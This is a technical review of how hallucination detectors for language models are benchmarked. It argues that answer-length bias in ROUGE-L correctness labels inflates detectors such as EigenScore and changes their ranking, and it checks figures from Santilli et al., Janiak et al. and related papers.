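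In this example, a worthless detector scores higher than a good one and the same as a perfect one. Real datasets are unlikely to be this bad, because the rule here mislabels every long correct answer and no short one.

Santilli and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind make the measured AUROC, M, higher than the true one. This is slightly too strong, because the argument only shows that M is higher than it would be with unrelated errors. For any useful detector, that value is below the true AUROC, so a strong detector with a mild dependence on length can still have a measured AUROC below its true one, though the drop is smaller than for competing detectors. A detector that benefits from length bias therefore won't necessarily score lower when it is re-evaluated with corrected labels.

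Ielanskyi et al. also give a formula for biased labels, but it doesn't cover this case. The formula keeps the two middle rows of the table at 0.5 by symmetry. That symmetry fails when the mislabelled answers are the long ones and the detector's score rises with length. For the length baseline in the example, the formula gives 0.67 instead of 0.83.

Neither the detector nor the labelling rule uses the other's output, so any correlation between scores and label errors must come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Length is one candidate. Santilli et al. suggest rare words as another, since they can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference, but leave this for future work.

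### The test on real answers

To test whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and detectors fixed and changed only the labels. They used four chat models of about 7 billion parameters: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, a more recent set of short factual questions. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so a correct answer was almost certain to be several times as long as its reference.

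They count six detection methods, or eight if the two versions of semantic entropy and the two trained probes count separately. Three of the methods use only the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of one answer, or to their alternatives:

- negative sequence probability, which multiplies the probabilities of all the answer's tokens and reverses the sign;
- perplexity, which averages over the tokens instead of multiplying;
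- mean token entropy, which averages how undecided the model was at each token.

Naive entropy and semantic entropy both use several sampled answers, but only semantic entropy groups them by meaning. Semantic entropy has versions with and without a length correction. The probes are small classifiers that read a hidden state. The test also included two length baselines, one counting tokens and the other characters.

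The labels came from seven measures, with ROUGE-L in two variants.

| Labelling rule | What it compares | Threshold for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, F1 | word overlap, in order | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L, recall | share of the reference found in the answer | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1, F1 | shared words | 0.1 |
| SQuAD F1 | shared words | 0.3 |
| BERTScore | embeddings of single tokens | 0.8 |
| SentenceBERT | embeddings of whole texts | 0.4 or 0.9 |
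| AlignScore | a model trained to judge whether two texts agree | 0.5 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | a prompted yes-or-no verdict | none |

AlignScore is built on RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, and was trained on tasks such as fact verification and paraphrase. Santilli and colleagues group it with the LLM judge because it is also a language model that evaluates the answer.

Santilli et al. had people rate 450 answers, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They left out SQuAD so that raters wouldn't have to read a passage first. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. This correction matters because if 60% of the answers are wrong, a rule that labels everything a hallucination agrees with people 60% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

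The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall. Most of the other overlap and embedding rules did poorly, and some showed no agreement, which the paper attributes to thresholds that don't suit these tasks and models. A lack of agreement is expected with an F1 threshold of 0.5 when answers are full sentences and references are single words, because nearly every answer then gets the same label.

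Poor agreement alone wouldn't change the ranking, because by the first case of the proof, random errors would pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 and keep the order the same. But the order did change from rule to rule, most of all for negative sequence probability, perplexity and the probes. Under the three rules closest to the human ratings, the order was more stable, although the AUROCs still varied somewhat. This is roughly what the first case predicts for small errors that are mostly unrelated to the scores.

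The remaining step was to check that length affects both the detector scores and the correctness labels. Several detector scores had significant rank correlations with answer length, some positive and some negative. Sequence probability is one of the affected scores because it tends to fall as tokens are added. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer 0.28, so the longer one looks more doubtful. Perplexity is the same for both answers in this example, but it can fall with length because a full sentence often repeats words from the question, which are easy to predict.

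Santilli and colleagues plotted each labelling rule's score against answer length, using only answers on which all the raters agreed. ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on length and favoured short answers. AlignScore showed no such dependence and clearly separated correct answers from wrong ones.

The length baselines provide the most direct evidence. Averaged over models and datasets, counting tokens or characters was competitive with the real detectors under overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last under the LLM judge and AlignScore. The answers were the same in both comparisons, so most of the baselines' apparent skill must have come from the labels. If longer answers had been wrong much more often, length would have ranked higher under the judge. A small real relation between length and error could remain, because a baseline can rank last and still have an AUROC above 0.5.

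The same mechanism may explain why sequence probability ranks high in the LM-Polygraph paper. It would also apply to a hidden-state detector, because the proof does not depend on where the scores come from.

### Why a better threshold doesn't fix ROUGE-L

The paper also measured agreement with the raters at different thresholds. For overlap and embedding rules, agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets. AlignScore agreed well with the raters over a wide range of thresholds. The main comparison already used the BERTScore threshold that agreed best with the human ratings, 0.8.

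A single ROUGE-L F1 threshold has to serve answers of every length. If the reference is "George Eliot", the wrong answer "It was George Orwell" has an F1 of 0.33, because it is short and contains one of the reference's two words. A correct sixteen-word sentence that names George Eliot and adds the date of *Middlemarch* has an F1 of only 0.22, so any threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one. A threshold tuned to one model's typical answer length may be wrong for a model that writes more.

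ROUGE-L recall, which ignores the answer's length, would give both of these answers the right label at a threshold of 1.0, but it would mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Santilli and colleagues still prefer an LLM judge, because recall agrees less with human judgments and models could exploit it by listing many guesses.

Recall's errors may also depend on length. An answer that lists guesses is longer than one that gives a single guess, so the wrong answers that recall accepts will tend to be long. In the example with 100 answers, suppose the rule labels all 50 correct answers properly but accepts 10 of the 25 long wrong ones. The length baseline then scores 0.40, below its true value of 0.5. A detector whose scores rise with length would also score lower than it should. The experiment probably contained few answers that list guesses, because the prompt asked for one brief sentence.

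### How far the judge labels can be trusted

The recommendation to use an LLM judge rests on fairly narrow evidence. All 450 human-rated answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, so it may be less accurate on answers from Falcon or Mistral. The study also covers only question answering, where there is usually a single right answer. Even people find it hard to judge the correctness of summaries and other open-ended text. Santilli and colleagues expect similar length problems there but did not test for them.

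A judge's errors can also correlate with a detector's scores. Santilli and colleagues are most concerned about using the same language model as the judge and as part of the detector, since the same mistake could then affect both. They argue that the effect should be small because the judge makes few errors.

Judges are also less consistent than a fixed formula. Ielanskyi and colleagues graded the same answers with many combinations of judge model, prompt and random sample. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, which means a 95% interval of about ±0.08. EigenScore's leads over the best baseline in *INSIDE* were mostly smaller than that. Some of the judge's variation moves all detectors up or down together without changing their order, so this comparison is a little unfair, but a lead of 0.02 under one judge is still weak evidence. Averaging the AUROCs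 from four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges helped little further.

Some of the disagreement between judges comes from faults in the dataset. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year". A better judge wouldn't remove these faults, but there is no obvious reason for them to favour long or short answers.

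### Which of the tested detectors read internal states

Of the methods Santilli et al. tested, only the two probes read hidden states. The rest use token probabilities or the text of the samples. Santilli et al. did not test EigenScore, the Hidden Score or the Attention Score. The proof covers these three if their scores depend on length, but the paper has no data on whether they do.

Each probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of the answer's last token, the same token that EigenScore uses. One probe learned from the LLM judge's labels and the other from ROUGE-L labels. For the ROUGE-L labels, the appendix specifies recall with a threshold of 0.5, but the figures are marked as using F1 above 0.5. The discrepancy matters because F1 labels would teach a probe to associate length with hallucination, while recall labels mostly would not.

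The probes' ranking changed greatly with the labelling rule, as expected, since a probe also learns the errors in its labels. In the example with 100 answers, a probe that had learned the faulty labels perfectly would give a high score to every wrong answer and every long correct one. Its AUROC would be 1.00 on those labels but only 0.75 on correct labels. A probe trained and scored on the same LLM judge's labels carries the same risk, although the judge makes fewer errors.

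EigenScore and the log-determinant scores have no training step, so they can't pick up label errors in this way and can only benefit from a length dependence already in the score. Ielanskyi and colleagues included EigenScore among 14 methods and counted how often each one finished in the top three on question-answering data. With labels from averaged judges, EigenScore did so in 12.5% of cases, compared with 21% for an average method and 31% for plain answer length. Its share doubled to 25% under the labelling rule most favourable to it. It appeared to do better on the longer outputs of code generation, where correctness is decided by unit tests, without any reference text.

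## Six detectors rescored with an LLM judge: Janiak et al.

*The Illusion of Progress* tests EigenScore and a log-determinant score called LogDet, neither of which Santilli and colleagues tested. Janiak and colleagues kept the answers and the detectors' scores fixed, and replaced the ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini. EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.686 for Llama and from 0.817 to 0.656 for Mistral. LogDet's was close to chance for Llama with either set of labels, and fell from 0.678 to 0.544 for Mistral.

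### The detectors and the data

Besides the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, Llama and Mistral answered 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. SQuAD's questions come with a passage that contains the answer, but the models answered without it, and the judge marked only about a quarter of their answers correct. The ROUGE-L labels used a threshold of 0.3, and the judge's labels counted refusals as hallucinations.

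Three of the six detectors use only token probabilities or the text of the answers. They are perplexity, length-normalised entropy (LN-entropy) and semantic entropy. The other three read hidden states:

- EigenScore, computed from ten samples per question. The temperature was 1.0, whereas *INSIDE* used 0.5, and Janiak and colleagues don't mention feature clipping.
- Effective rank, or eRank, which Janiak and colleagues adapted as a new detector. It takes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the final layer's hidden states, divides them by their sum, and raises e to the power of their entropy. If the hidden states spread evenly over k directions, eRank is k.
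- LogDet, which they take from LLM-Check.

Janiak and colleagues don't say exactly how they computed LogDet. Their appendix describes it in one sentence as the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, without giving a formula, layer or normalisation. This fits the Hidden Score of Sriramanan and colleagues better than their Attention Score, which uses attention maps. The Hidden Score also divides by the number of tokens. LogDet probably does too, because an undivided log-determinant would rise almost in step with length, and LogDet's correlation with length is weak. Still, the LogDet results are evidence about a score of this type, and may not match what LLM-Check's own code would produce.

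### Results without examples in the prompt

Each cell gives the AUROC on ROUGE-L labels and then the AUROC on the judge's labels, for the prompt without worked examples.

| Model | Detector | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.733 → 0.789 | 0.715 → 0.725 |
| Llama | LN-entropy | 0.521 → 0.605 | 0.558 → 0.611 | 0.563 → 0.636 | 0.547 → 0.617 |
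| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.707 → 0.705 | 0.769 → 0.832 | 0.751 → 0.760 |
| Llama | EigenScore | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.720 → 0.638 | 0.752 → 0.734 | 0.763 → 0.686 |
| Llama | eRank | 0.825 → 0.632 | 0.754 → 0.621 | 0.717 → 0.660 | 0.765 → 0.638 |
| Llama | LogDet | 0.511 → 0.515 | 0.521 → 0.536 | 0.604 → 0.509 | 0.545 → 0.520 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.516 → 0.500 | 0.843 → 0.627 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
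| Mistral | LN-entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.734 → 0.657 | 0.586 → 0.596 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.784 → 0.701 | 0.726 → 0.707 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Mistral | EigenScore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.803 → 0.648 | 0.775 → 0.652 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Mistral | eRank | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.518 → 0.511 | 0.851 → 0.645 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| Mistral | LogDet | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.562 → 0.518 | 0.843 → 0.606 | 0.678 → 0.544 |

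Most of the AUROCs fall, but 8 of the 36 rise, and 7 of those 8 are for Llama. We would expect a rise if ROUGE-L's errors were unrelated to the detector's scores. EigenScore and eRank fall in all six comparisons.

The order of the detectors changes too. EigenScore beats semantic entropy in five of the six comparisons on ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy wins all six on the judge's labels, by 0.053 to 0.098. Label errors unrelated to the detectors' scores would preserve the order, so they could not produce this reversal.

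The ROUGE-L labels helped EigenScore by more than the size of its drop suggests. For Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labels 92.2% of the answers as hallucinations and the judge labels 61.0%. If the judge is always right, at most 66% of ROUGE-L's hallucinations are real ones. By the formula for unrelated errors, the ROUGE-L labels should then have lowered EigenScore's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.61 or less, but they raised it to 0.873. The errors in the ROUGE-L labels must therefore follow EigenScore's values closely. Length is the most likely link, because EigenScore has a correlation of 0.89 with length for Mistral.

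Changing the labels matters less for LogDet, because only one of its AUROCs was high on ROUGE-L labels. On the judge's labels, five of its six AUROCs are between 0.508 and 0.536. With this many questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.01, so most of these are hard to tell from chance. The sixth, for Mistral on TriviaQA, is 0.606. It was 0.843 on ROUGE-L labels, and this drop accounts for more than half of the fall in LogDet's Mistral average.

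Janiak and colleagues developed one of the six detectors, eRank. On ROUGE-L labels, it had the best average of the six for Llama and the highest single score in the table, 0.925. On the judge's labels, it ranked fourth for both models. They present this as a negative result and as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who are developing a method.

### The 45.9% figure

The abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. This figure is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584 under the LLM judge. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower value. A percentage drop normally uses the starting value, which gives 31.5%. Calculated that way, EigenScore's reported drop of 30.4% on the same data becomes 23.4%. Their later comparison of prompts does divide by the ROUGE-L value, so the drop in EigenScore's Llama average is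 11.4% in one table and 10.0% in another.

Neither percentage means very much, because chance performance is an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity lost 76% of its AUROC above 0.5 in this example, and EigenScore lost 55%. The absolute differences, 0.268 and 0.204, are easier to interpret.

The perplexity result has another problem. High perplexity is supposed to signal a hallucination, but Janiak and colleagues report that Mistral's perplexity falls as answers get longer, and ROUGE-L labels nearly all of the long answers as hallucinations. Perplexity used in the normal direction should therefore have scored below 0.5 on these labels. Janiak and colleagues probably chose each detector's direction after seeing which way it worked. This would also explain why none of the 144 AUROCs they report for these six detectors, with and without examples, is below 0.5, even though several are close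 to it. If so, the biggest drop in the paper belongs to a detector that treated *low* perplexity as the sign of a hallucination.

Choosing the direction afterwards can also hide changes. A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on one set of labels and 0.40 on the other would appear in the table as 0.60 both times. This is less of a worry for EigenScore, because its values are all well above 0.5 and its correlation with length is strongly positive for both models.

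Another reason to doubt perplexity's AUROC of 0.516 for Mistral on SQuAD is that the paper's repetition test probably gives the same quantity as 0.842. The test starts from Mistral AUROCs of 0.852, 0.842 and 0.843 on the three datasets, and the first and third exactly match perplexity's ROUGE-L results.

Janiak and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which shows larger drops. Most of that is an artefact, because a detector that guesses has a PR-AUC equal to the share of answers labelled as hallucinations, and the judge labels far fewer answers that way than ROUGE-L does. EigenScore's PR-AUC for Mistral on NQ-Open fell from 0.957 to 0.698, but the chance level fell from 0.922 to 0.610, so its lead over chance grew. Some of the other PR-AUC values can't be right as described. Perplexity has a PR-AUC of 0.664 on the same ROUGE-L labels, but with 92.2% hallucinations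 even the worst possible ranking would get about 0.78. Perhaps the calculation treated hallucinations as the positive class for some detectors and correct answers as the positive class for others.

### Adding five examples to the prompt

The two kinds of label agree better when the prompt includes five worked examples, each a question with an answer of one or two words. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets, again with ROUGE-L first.

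| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.777 → 0.635 |
| LN-entropy | 0.738 → 0.759 | 0.754 → 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 → 0.773 | 0.750 → 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.761 → 0.746 | 0.760 → 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.707 → 0.678 | 0.830 → 0.697 |
| LogDet | 0.659 → 0.648 | 0.679 → 0.641 |

EigenScore's drop shrinks from 0.077 to 0.015 for Llama and from 0.161 to 0.066 for Mistral. But for Mistral, LN-entropy's drop doubles and eRank's hardly changes.

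These runs are probably the closer comparison with *INSIDE*, whose models mostly gave answers of a few words. They suggest that label errors inflated *INSIDE*'s results less than the runs without examples would imply. The comparison is still rough because *INSIDE* used older models without chat training and a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5.

On the judge's labels, LogDet is near chance when the prompt contains no examples, but adding examples raises its average from 0.520 to 0.648 for Llama and from 0.544 to 0.641 for Mistral. However, the answer's token count alone reaches 0.671 and 0.693 on the same labels, so LogDet may only be picking up the form of the answer.

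Refusals partly explain the results for Llama, since they should be easy to tell from one-word answers. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 questions on NQ-Open and 924 on SQuAD, about 27% of the answers that the judge labeled as hallucinations on each dataset. If EigenScore ranked every refusal on NQ-Open above every correct answer, its AUROC of 0.744 there would correspond to only 0.65 on the answers that are actually wrong. Mistral refused much less often, only 11 times on TriviaQA, and LogDet still scored 0.630 there, so refusals can't be the whole explanation.

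This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the examples also change the answers. The model refuses more and writes less, and its wrong answers may also differ. Janiak and colleagues warn that some of the apparent improvement may come from answers that better match the format of the references.

### The human study

These results depend on the judge's labels being better than ROUGE-L's. To check this, Janiak and colleagues had three annotators mark each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799. The researchers then compared both sets of automatic labels with the human consensus, counting refusals as incorrect.

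| | Precision | Recall | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision here is the share of the answers labelled as hallucinations that people also judged to be wrong. Recall is the share of the wrong answers that got the hallucination label. With 200 answers, these rates fit only one set of counts. People judged 70 answers wrong and 130 correct. Both methods caught 67 of the 70. ROUGE-L also labelled 100 of the 130 correct answers as hallucinations, while the judge did this to 24. That makes ROUGE-L right on 97 answers and the judge right on 173. (The counts also reproduce the last column if it is Cohen's kappa.)

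ROUGE-L missed very few hallucinations, but it marked many correct answers as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* describes this inconsistently. The published version correctly says that ROUGE has high recall and low precision, but a paragraph later it refers to ROUGE's "high precision" and says that it fails to capture many critical errors. The August 2025 preprint made the same mistake in both places. The published discussion still says that overlap measures consistently reward fluent but false answers, although in this sample ROUGE-L accepted only 3 false answers and rejected 100 correct ones.

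However, the 200 answers are not typical of Mistral's output, because Janiak and colleagues selected for cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, to study how ROUGE fails. The appendix reads as if all 200 were conflicts, but that is impossible, because both methods caught nearly all of the same 70 wrong answers. The main text describes a "balanced representation" of conflicting cases, and the counts are consistent with anywhere from 76 to 130 conflicts. If there were 100, the judge was right in 88 of them and ROUGE-L in 12, and both were wrong on 15 of the other 100 answers.

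This allows a rough correction. On the full NQ-Open set, Mistral's two accuracy figures differ by 31 percentage points without examples in the prompt and by 15 with them, so the two methods must disagree on at least that share of the answers. If the methods mislabel conflicts and non-conflicts at the same rates as in the sample, ROUGE-L mislabels about 38% of all answers without examples and 26% with them, compared with 51.5% in the sample. The judge's error rate is about 14% in all three cases. ROUGE-L is still much worse than the judge, but by less than the human study suggests.

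Janiak and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't have this selection problem. On the full datasets, without examples in the prompt, they tested how well ROUGE-L scores separate the answers that the judge labels correct from the rest. The AUROC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, higher than for any of the four alternatives they tried, which included BERTScore and BLEU (another word-overlap measure). ROUGE-L's precision against the judge was 0.73 and 0.63, far above the 0.401 in the human study. With examples, the AUROCs rose to 0.921 and 0.878.

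These numbers are respectable, but they are consistent with the changes in the detectors' results for two reasons. First, they were computed using ROUGE-L as a continuous score, whereas the labels come from a cutoff of 0.3, which labels too many answers as hallucinations. Second, even fairly accurate labels can reverse the order of two detectors if the remaining errors depend on length.

To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, Janiak and colleagues compared its labels with those of GPT-4.1, a larger model, and got kappas of 0.883 on NQ-Open, 0.854 on SQuAD and 0.939 on TriviaQA. They dropped a fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, where the kappa was only 0.714. Agreement between two models from the same company is limited evidence of accuracy, since they may make the same mistakes. The judge's prompt, as printed, opens with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible and contains no instruction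 to grade, so GPT-4o-mini had to infer the task from four graded examples, two of which are refusals.

Unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers provided the human labels. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, say they did not print the annotators' instructions because they followed another paper's guidelines. A reader of the paper alone can't tell how the annotators labeled a right answer with a false detail added, which matters most for long answers.

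### Beyond two models and one judge

Llama and Mistral gave quite different results despite their similar sizes of 8 and 7 billion parameters. Changing the labels barely moved perplexity's average for Llama but lowered it by 0.167 for Mistral. Mistral's answers matched the references less closely, so ROUGE-L mislabelled more of them. A third model could differ from both by just as much, and the data don't show how a much larger model would behave. The general finding that overlap labels can heavily favour some detectors should carry over to other models, but the sizes of the drops probably won't.

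*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the log-determinant scores, LLM-Check's Attention Score, on other models. It used Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller models, six question-answering datasets, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The AUROCs ranged from 0.493 to 0.594, well below the 0.723 that Sriramanan and colleagues reported for long, human-annotated passages. These results show that the Attention Score is weak on short answers, but the study did not use ROUGE-L labels, so we can't tell whether overlap labels would have hidden this weakness.

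They also trained a logistic regression on the judge's labels, with each attention head's log-determinant as a separate input. It scored between 0.690 and 0.848 on the same datasets. The attention maps therefore contain information that predicts the labels, and summing over the heads loses most of it. The classifier may still have partly learned answer length.

Variation between topics may be another reason for LogDet's weak results. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* tested the Hidden Score on Llama-3.1-8B with templated answers, where each false answer was the right number plus an offset. The labels are therefore correct by construction, and the right and wrong answers are almost equally long. For the largest errors, using the best layer in each case, the AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on the years of historical events and 0.53 on counting words.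 It was only 0.57 on the three together, because the score varied more between topics than between right and wrong answers. NQ-Open and TriviaQA mix many topics, so such a score could do badly on them even with perfect labels.

EigenScore's AUROCs on the judge's labels, between 0.638 and 0.734 without examples, are many standard errors above chance. The judge adds some uncertainty, since Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of judge and prompt alone can give an AUROC a standard deviation of 0.04, and Janiak and colleagues report a single run. But EigenScore's average drops without examples, 0.077 and 0.161, are larger than 0.04, and it scores below semantic entropy on every dataset. LogDet's average drop of 0.025 for Llama could easily be noise.

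The judge's own mistakes probably make EigenScore look slightly worse than it is. If those mistakes are unrelated to EigenScore's values and about as common as in the human study, its measured AUROC of 0.669 for Mistral on NQ-Open corresponds to a true AUROC a little above 0.7. If the judge is also harsher on long answers, the correction would lower the AUROC instead, because part of the measured value would still come from answer length.

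## Answer length as a detector: correlations, baselines and the repetition test

With an LLM judge's labels, EigenScore's average AUROC is between 0.66 and 0.75, depending on the model and the prompt. Janiak and colleagues also tested detectors that use only answer length, and found that the mean length of ten sampled answers does about as well. What this means for EigenScore depends on whether length predicts the judge's labels because wrong answers really are longer or because the judge is harsher on long answers.

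### Correlations with length

The table gives the Pearson correlation between each detector's scores and answer length.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| LN-entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 |

Janiak and colleagues don't say which datasets or prompts these figures come from, or whether "length" means the length of the scored answer or the average length of the samples. The correlations of perplexity and LN-entropy with length change sign between the two models, so how a detector's score varies with length depends partly on how the model writes. EigenScore and eRank rise steeply with length for both models.

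A detector's scores can correlate with answer length even if the detector does not rely on length. If wrong answers are longer, any detector that finds them will tend to give long answers higher scores. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests for this with a confidence score from the answer's first token. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with length for a Llama model was −0.16, and it shrank to −0.02 after a linear correction for correctness. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so most of the correlation there came from something other than correctness.

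Correctness can explain very little of EigenScore's correlation with answer length. Judging by their AUROCs, and assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, EigenScore and answer length each correlate with the judge's labels at about 0.25 to 0.4. If they were related only through correctness, their correlation with each other would be the product of those two correlations, or about 0.1. The actual figures are 0.83 and 0.89. Either length affects EigenScore directly, or both depend on something that correctness captures poorly, such as how unsure the model is.

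LogDet has the weakest correlation with length for both models, so length alone does not explain its poor results on the judge's labels. Without examples in the prompt, LogDet is close to chance for both models while a plain token count scores 0.64, so it would have done better if it had followed length more closely.

The correlation is weak overall but may be stronger on TriviaQA, where LogDet scored 0.843 for Mistral on ROUGE-L labels and 0.606 on the judge's labels. If the judge's labels are right and ROUGE-L's errors were unrelated to LogDet, LogDet could have scored no more than about 0.55 on ROUGE-L labels. On that dataset, LogDet must vary with answer length or something closely tied to it.

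### Three length baselines

The three baselines are the number of tokens in a single answer, the mean number of tokens over several sampled answers, and the standard deviation of their token counts. If nine samples have 2 tokens each and the tenth has 42, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 12. If all ten have 40 tokens, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 0. The standard deviation is therefore a crude measure of disagreement between samples, and like EigenScore it misses an error that the model repeats in every sample.

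The table shows the detectors' AUROCs on the judge's labels, averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. I grouped the detectors by how many answers they need.

| Detector | Answers needed | Llama, with examples | Mistral, with examples | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.656 |
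| Mean length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Standard deviation of length | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.530 |
| eRank | 1 | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.638 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 1 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.520 | 0.544 |
| Length | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.644 |

The main text of *The Illusion of Progress* reports the baselines only for prompts with five worked examples, and leaves LogDet out of that comparison. LogDet's figures and those for prompts without examples are in the appendix. (The main text also has 0.747 for EigenScore with Llama, where the appendix has 0.746.)

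Mean length and EigenScore need the same ten samples, so the comparison is fair. With examples in the prompt, EigenScore's average AUROC is 0.025 higher than mean length's for Llama and 0.019 lower for Mistral. Without examples, it is about 0.01 higher for both. On these data, reading the hidden states improves average AUROC little or not at all over counting tokens.

Among the detectors that need only one answer, eRank and length score too close to separate when the prompt includes examples. LogDet scores lower than length in all four columns.

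The standard deviation is much less reliable than Janiak and colleagues suggest when they single it out as particularly effective. It beats EigenScore for Llama with examples but has the lowest score in the table for Mistral. The best of the three baselines differs between the two models, and picking it after seeing the results gives length an unfair advantage.

Semantic entropy has the highest average of these seven detectors in every column. *The Illusion of Progress* claims in its introduction that simple length measures can match or outperform detectors like semantic entropy, but with examples in the prompt this holds in only two of six cases. Mean length ties with semantic entropy for Llama on NQ-Open, at 0.730, and beats it for Mistral on SQuAD, 0.705 to 0.698. Without examples, semantic entropy leads mean length by 0.080 for Llama and 0.067 for Mistral.

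Length does far better on ROUGE-L labels. Without examples, the length of a single answer has an average AUROC of 0.790 for Llama and 0.908 for Mistral, higher than any of the six real detectors. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers it reaches 0.934, higher than even eRank's 0.925. Including this baseline would have shown researchers at once that something was wrong with the labels.

### The repetition test

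Janiak and colleagues duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers to show that length can change a detector's AUROC even when the facts stay the same.

| Dataset | Original | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

They don't name the detector or the labels. Apart from the SQuAD mismatch mentioned earlier, the starting values suggest that the detector is perplexity, evaluated on ROUGE-L labels without examples in the prompt. No other detector matches these values on both NQ-Open and TriviaQA.

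If the labels do come from ROUGE-L, repeating a correct answer can change its label to hallucination. For example, the answer "It is Ottawa" has an F1 of 2/4, or 0.5, against the reference "Ottawa", and passes the threshold of 0.3. Written twice, it has six words and an F1 of 2/7, or 0.29, so it is labeled a hallucination. Written five times, an answer that contains the whole reference passes only if the original was at most 1.13 times as long as the reference. A one-word answer to a one-word reference still passes, since "Ottawa" written five times has an F1 of 2/6, or 0.33.

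Repetition therefore turns the correctness label into nearly a test of whether the original answer was extremely short, which a detector that follows length can predict very well. This demonstrates the problem with the overlap labels well, but it needed a control. A judge should give "It is Ottawa. It is Ottawa." the same label as the original, so running the test again with the judge's labels would have shown how much of the rise came from the overlap labels. Repetition may also have changed the perplexity scores, because models easily predict copied text.

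Janiak and colleagues also conclude that length-based detectors fail to distinguish repetition from hallucination. This is true when a single answer repeats itself. But tripling the length of every answer in a dataset keeps the answers in the same order by length, so the length baseline's AUROC on fixed labels doesn't change.

### Why wrong answers run longer

The Mistral answers that the judge labels wrong are longer than those it labels correct, and they vary more in length. Janiak and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and because an early error leads to further errors and more text.

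*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) gives a more specific account of the first cause. It reports that four models were more uncertain when their responses were longer, with uncertainty rising sharply at around three tokens. When a model is confident, an informative token usually stands out as the first choice. When it is unsure, the probabilities are flatter and it may start with a safe, uninformative word, such as one from the question. A sentence can't usually end there, so the model has to keep writing.

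The evidence that errors accumulate is weaker. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. When they planted a false detail in the first sentence and had the model continue, the later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong but did not affect the facts after that. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it can state reliably. Biographies are very different from one-line answers, but if errors barely accumulate over 500 words, accumulation is unlikely to explain much in a short answer.

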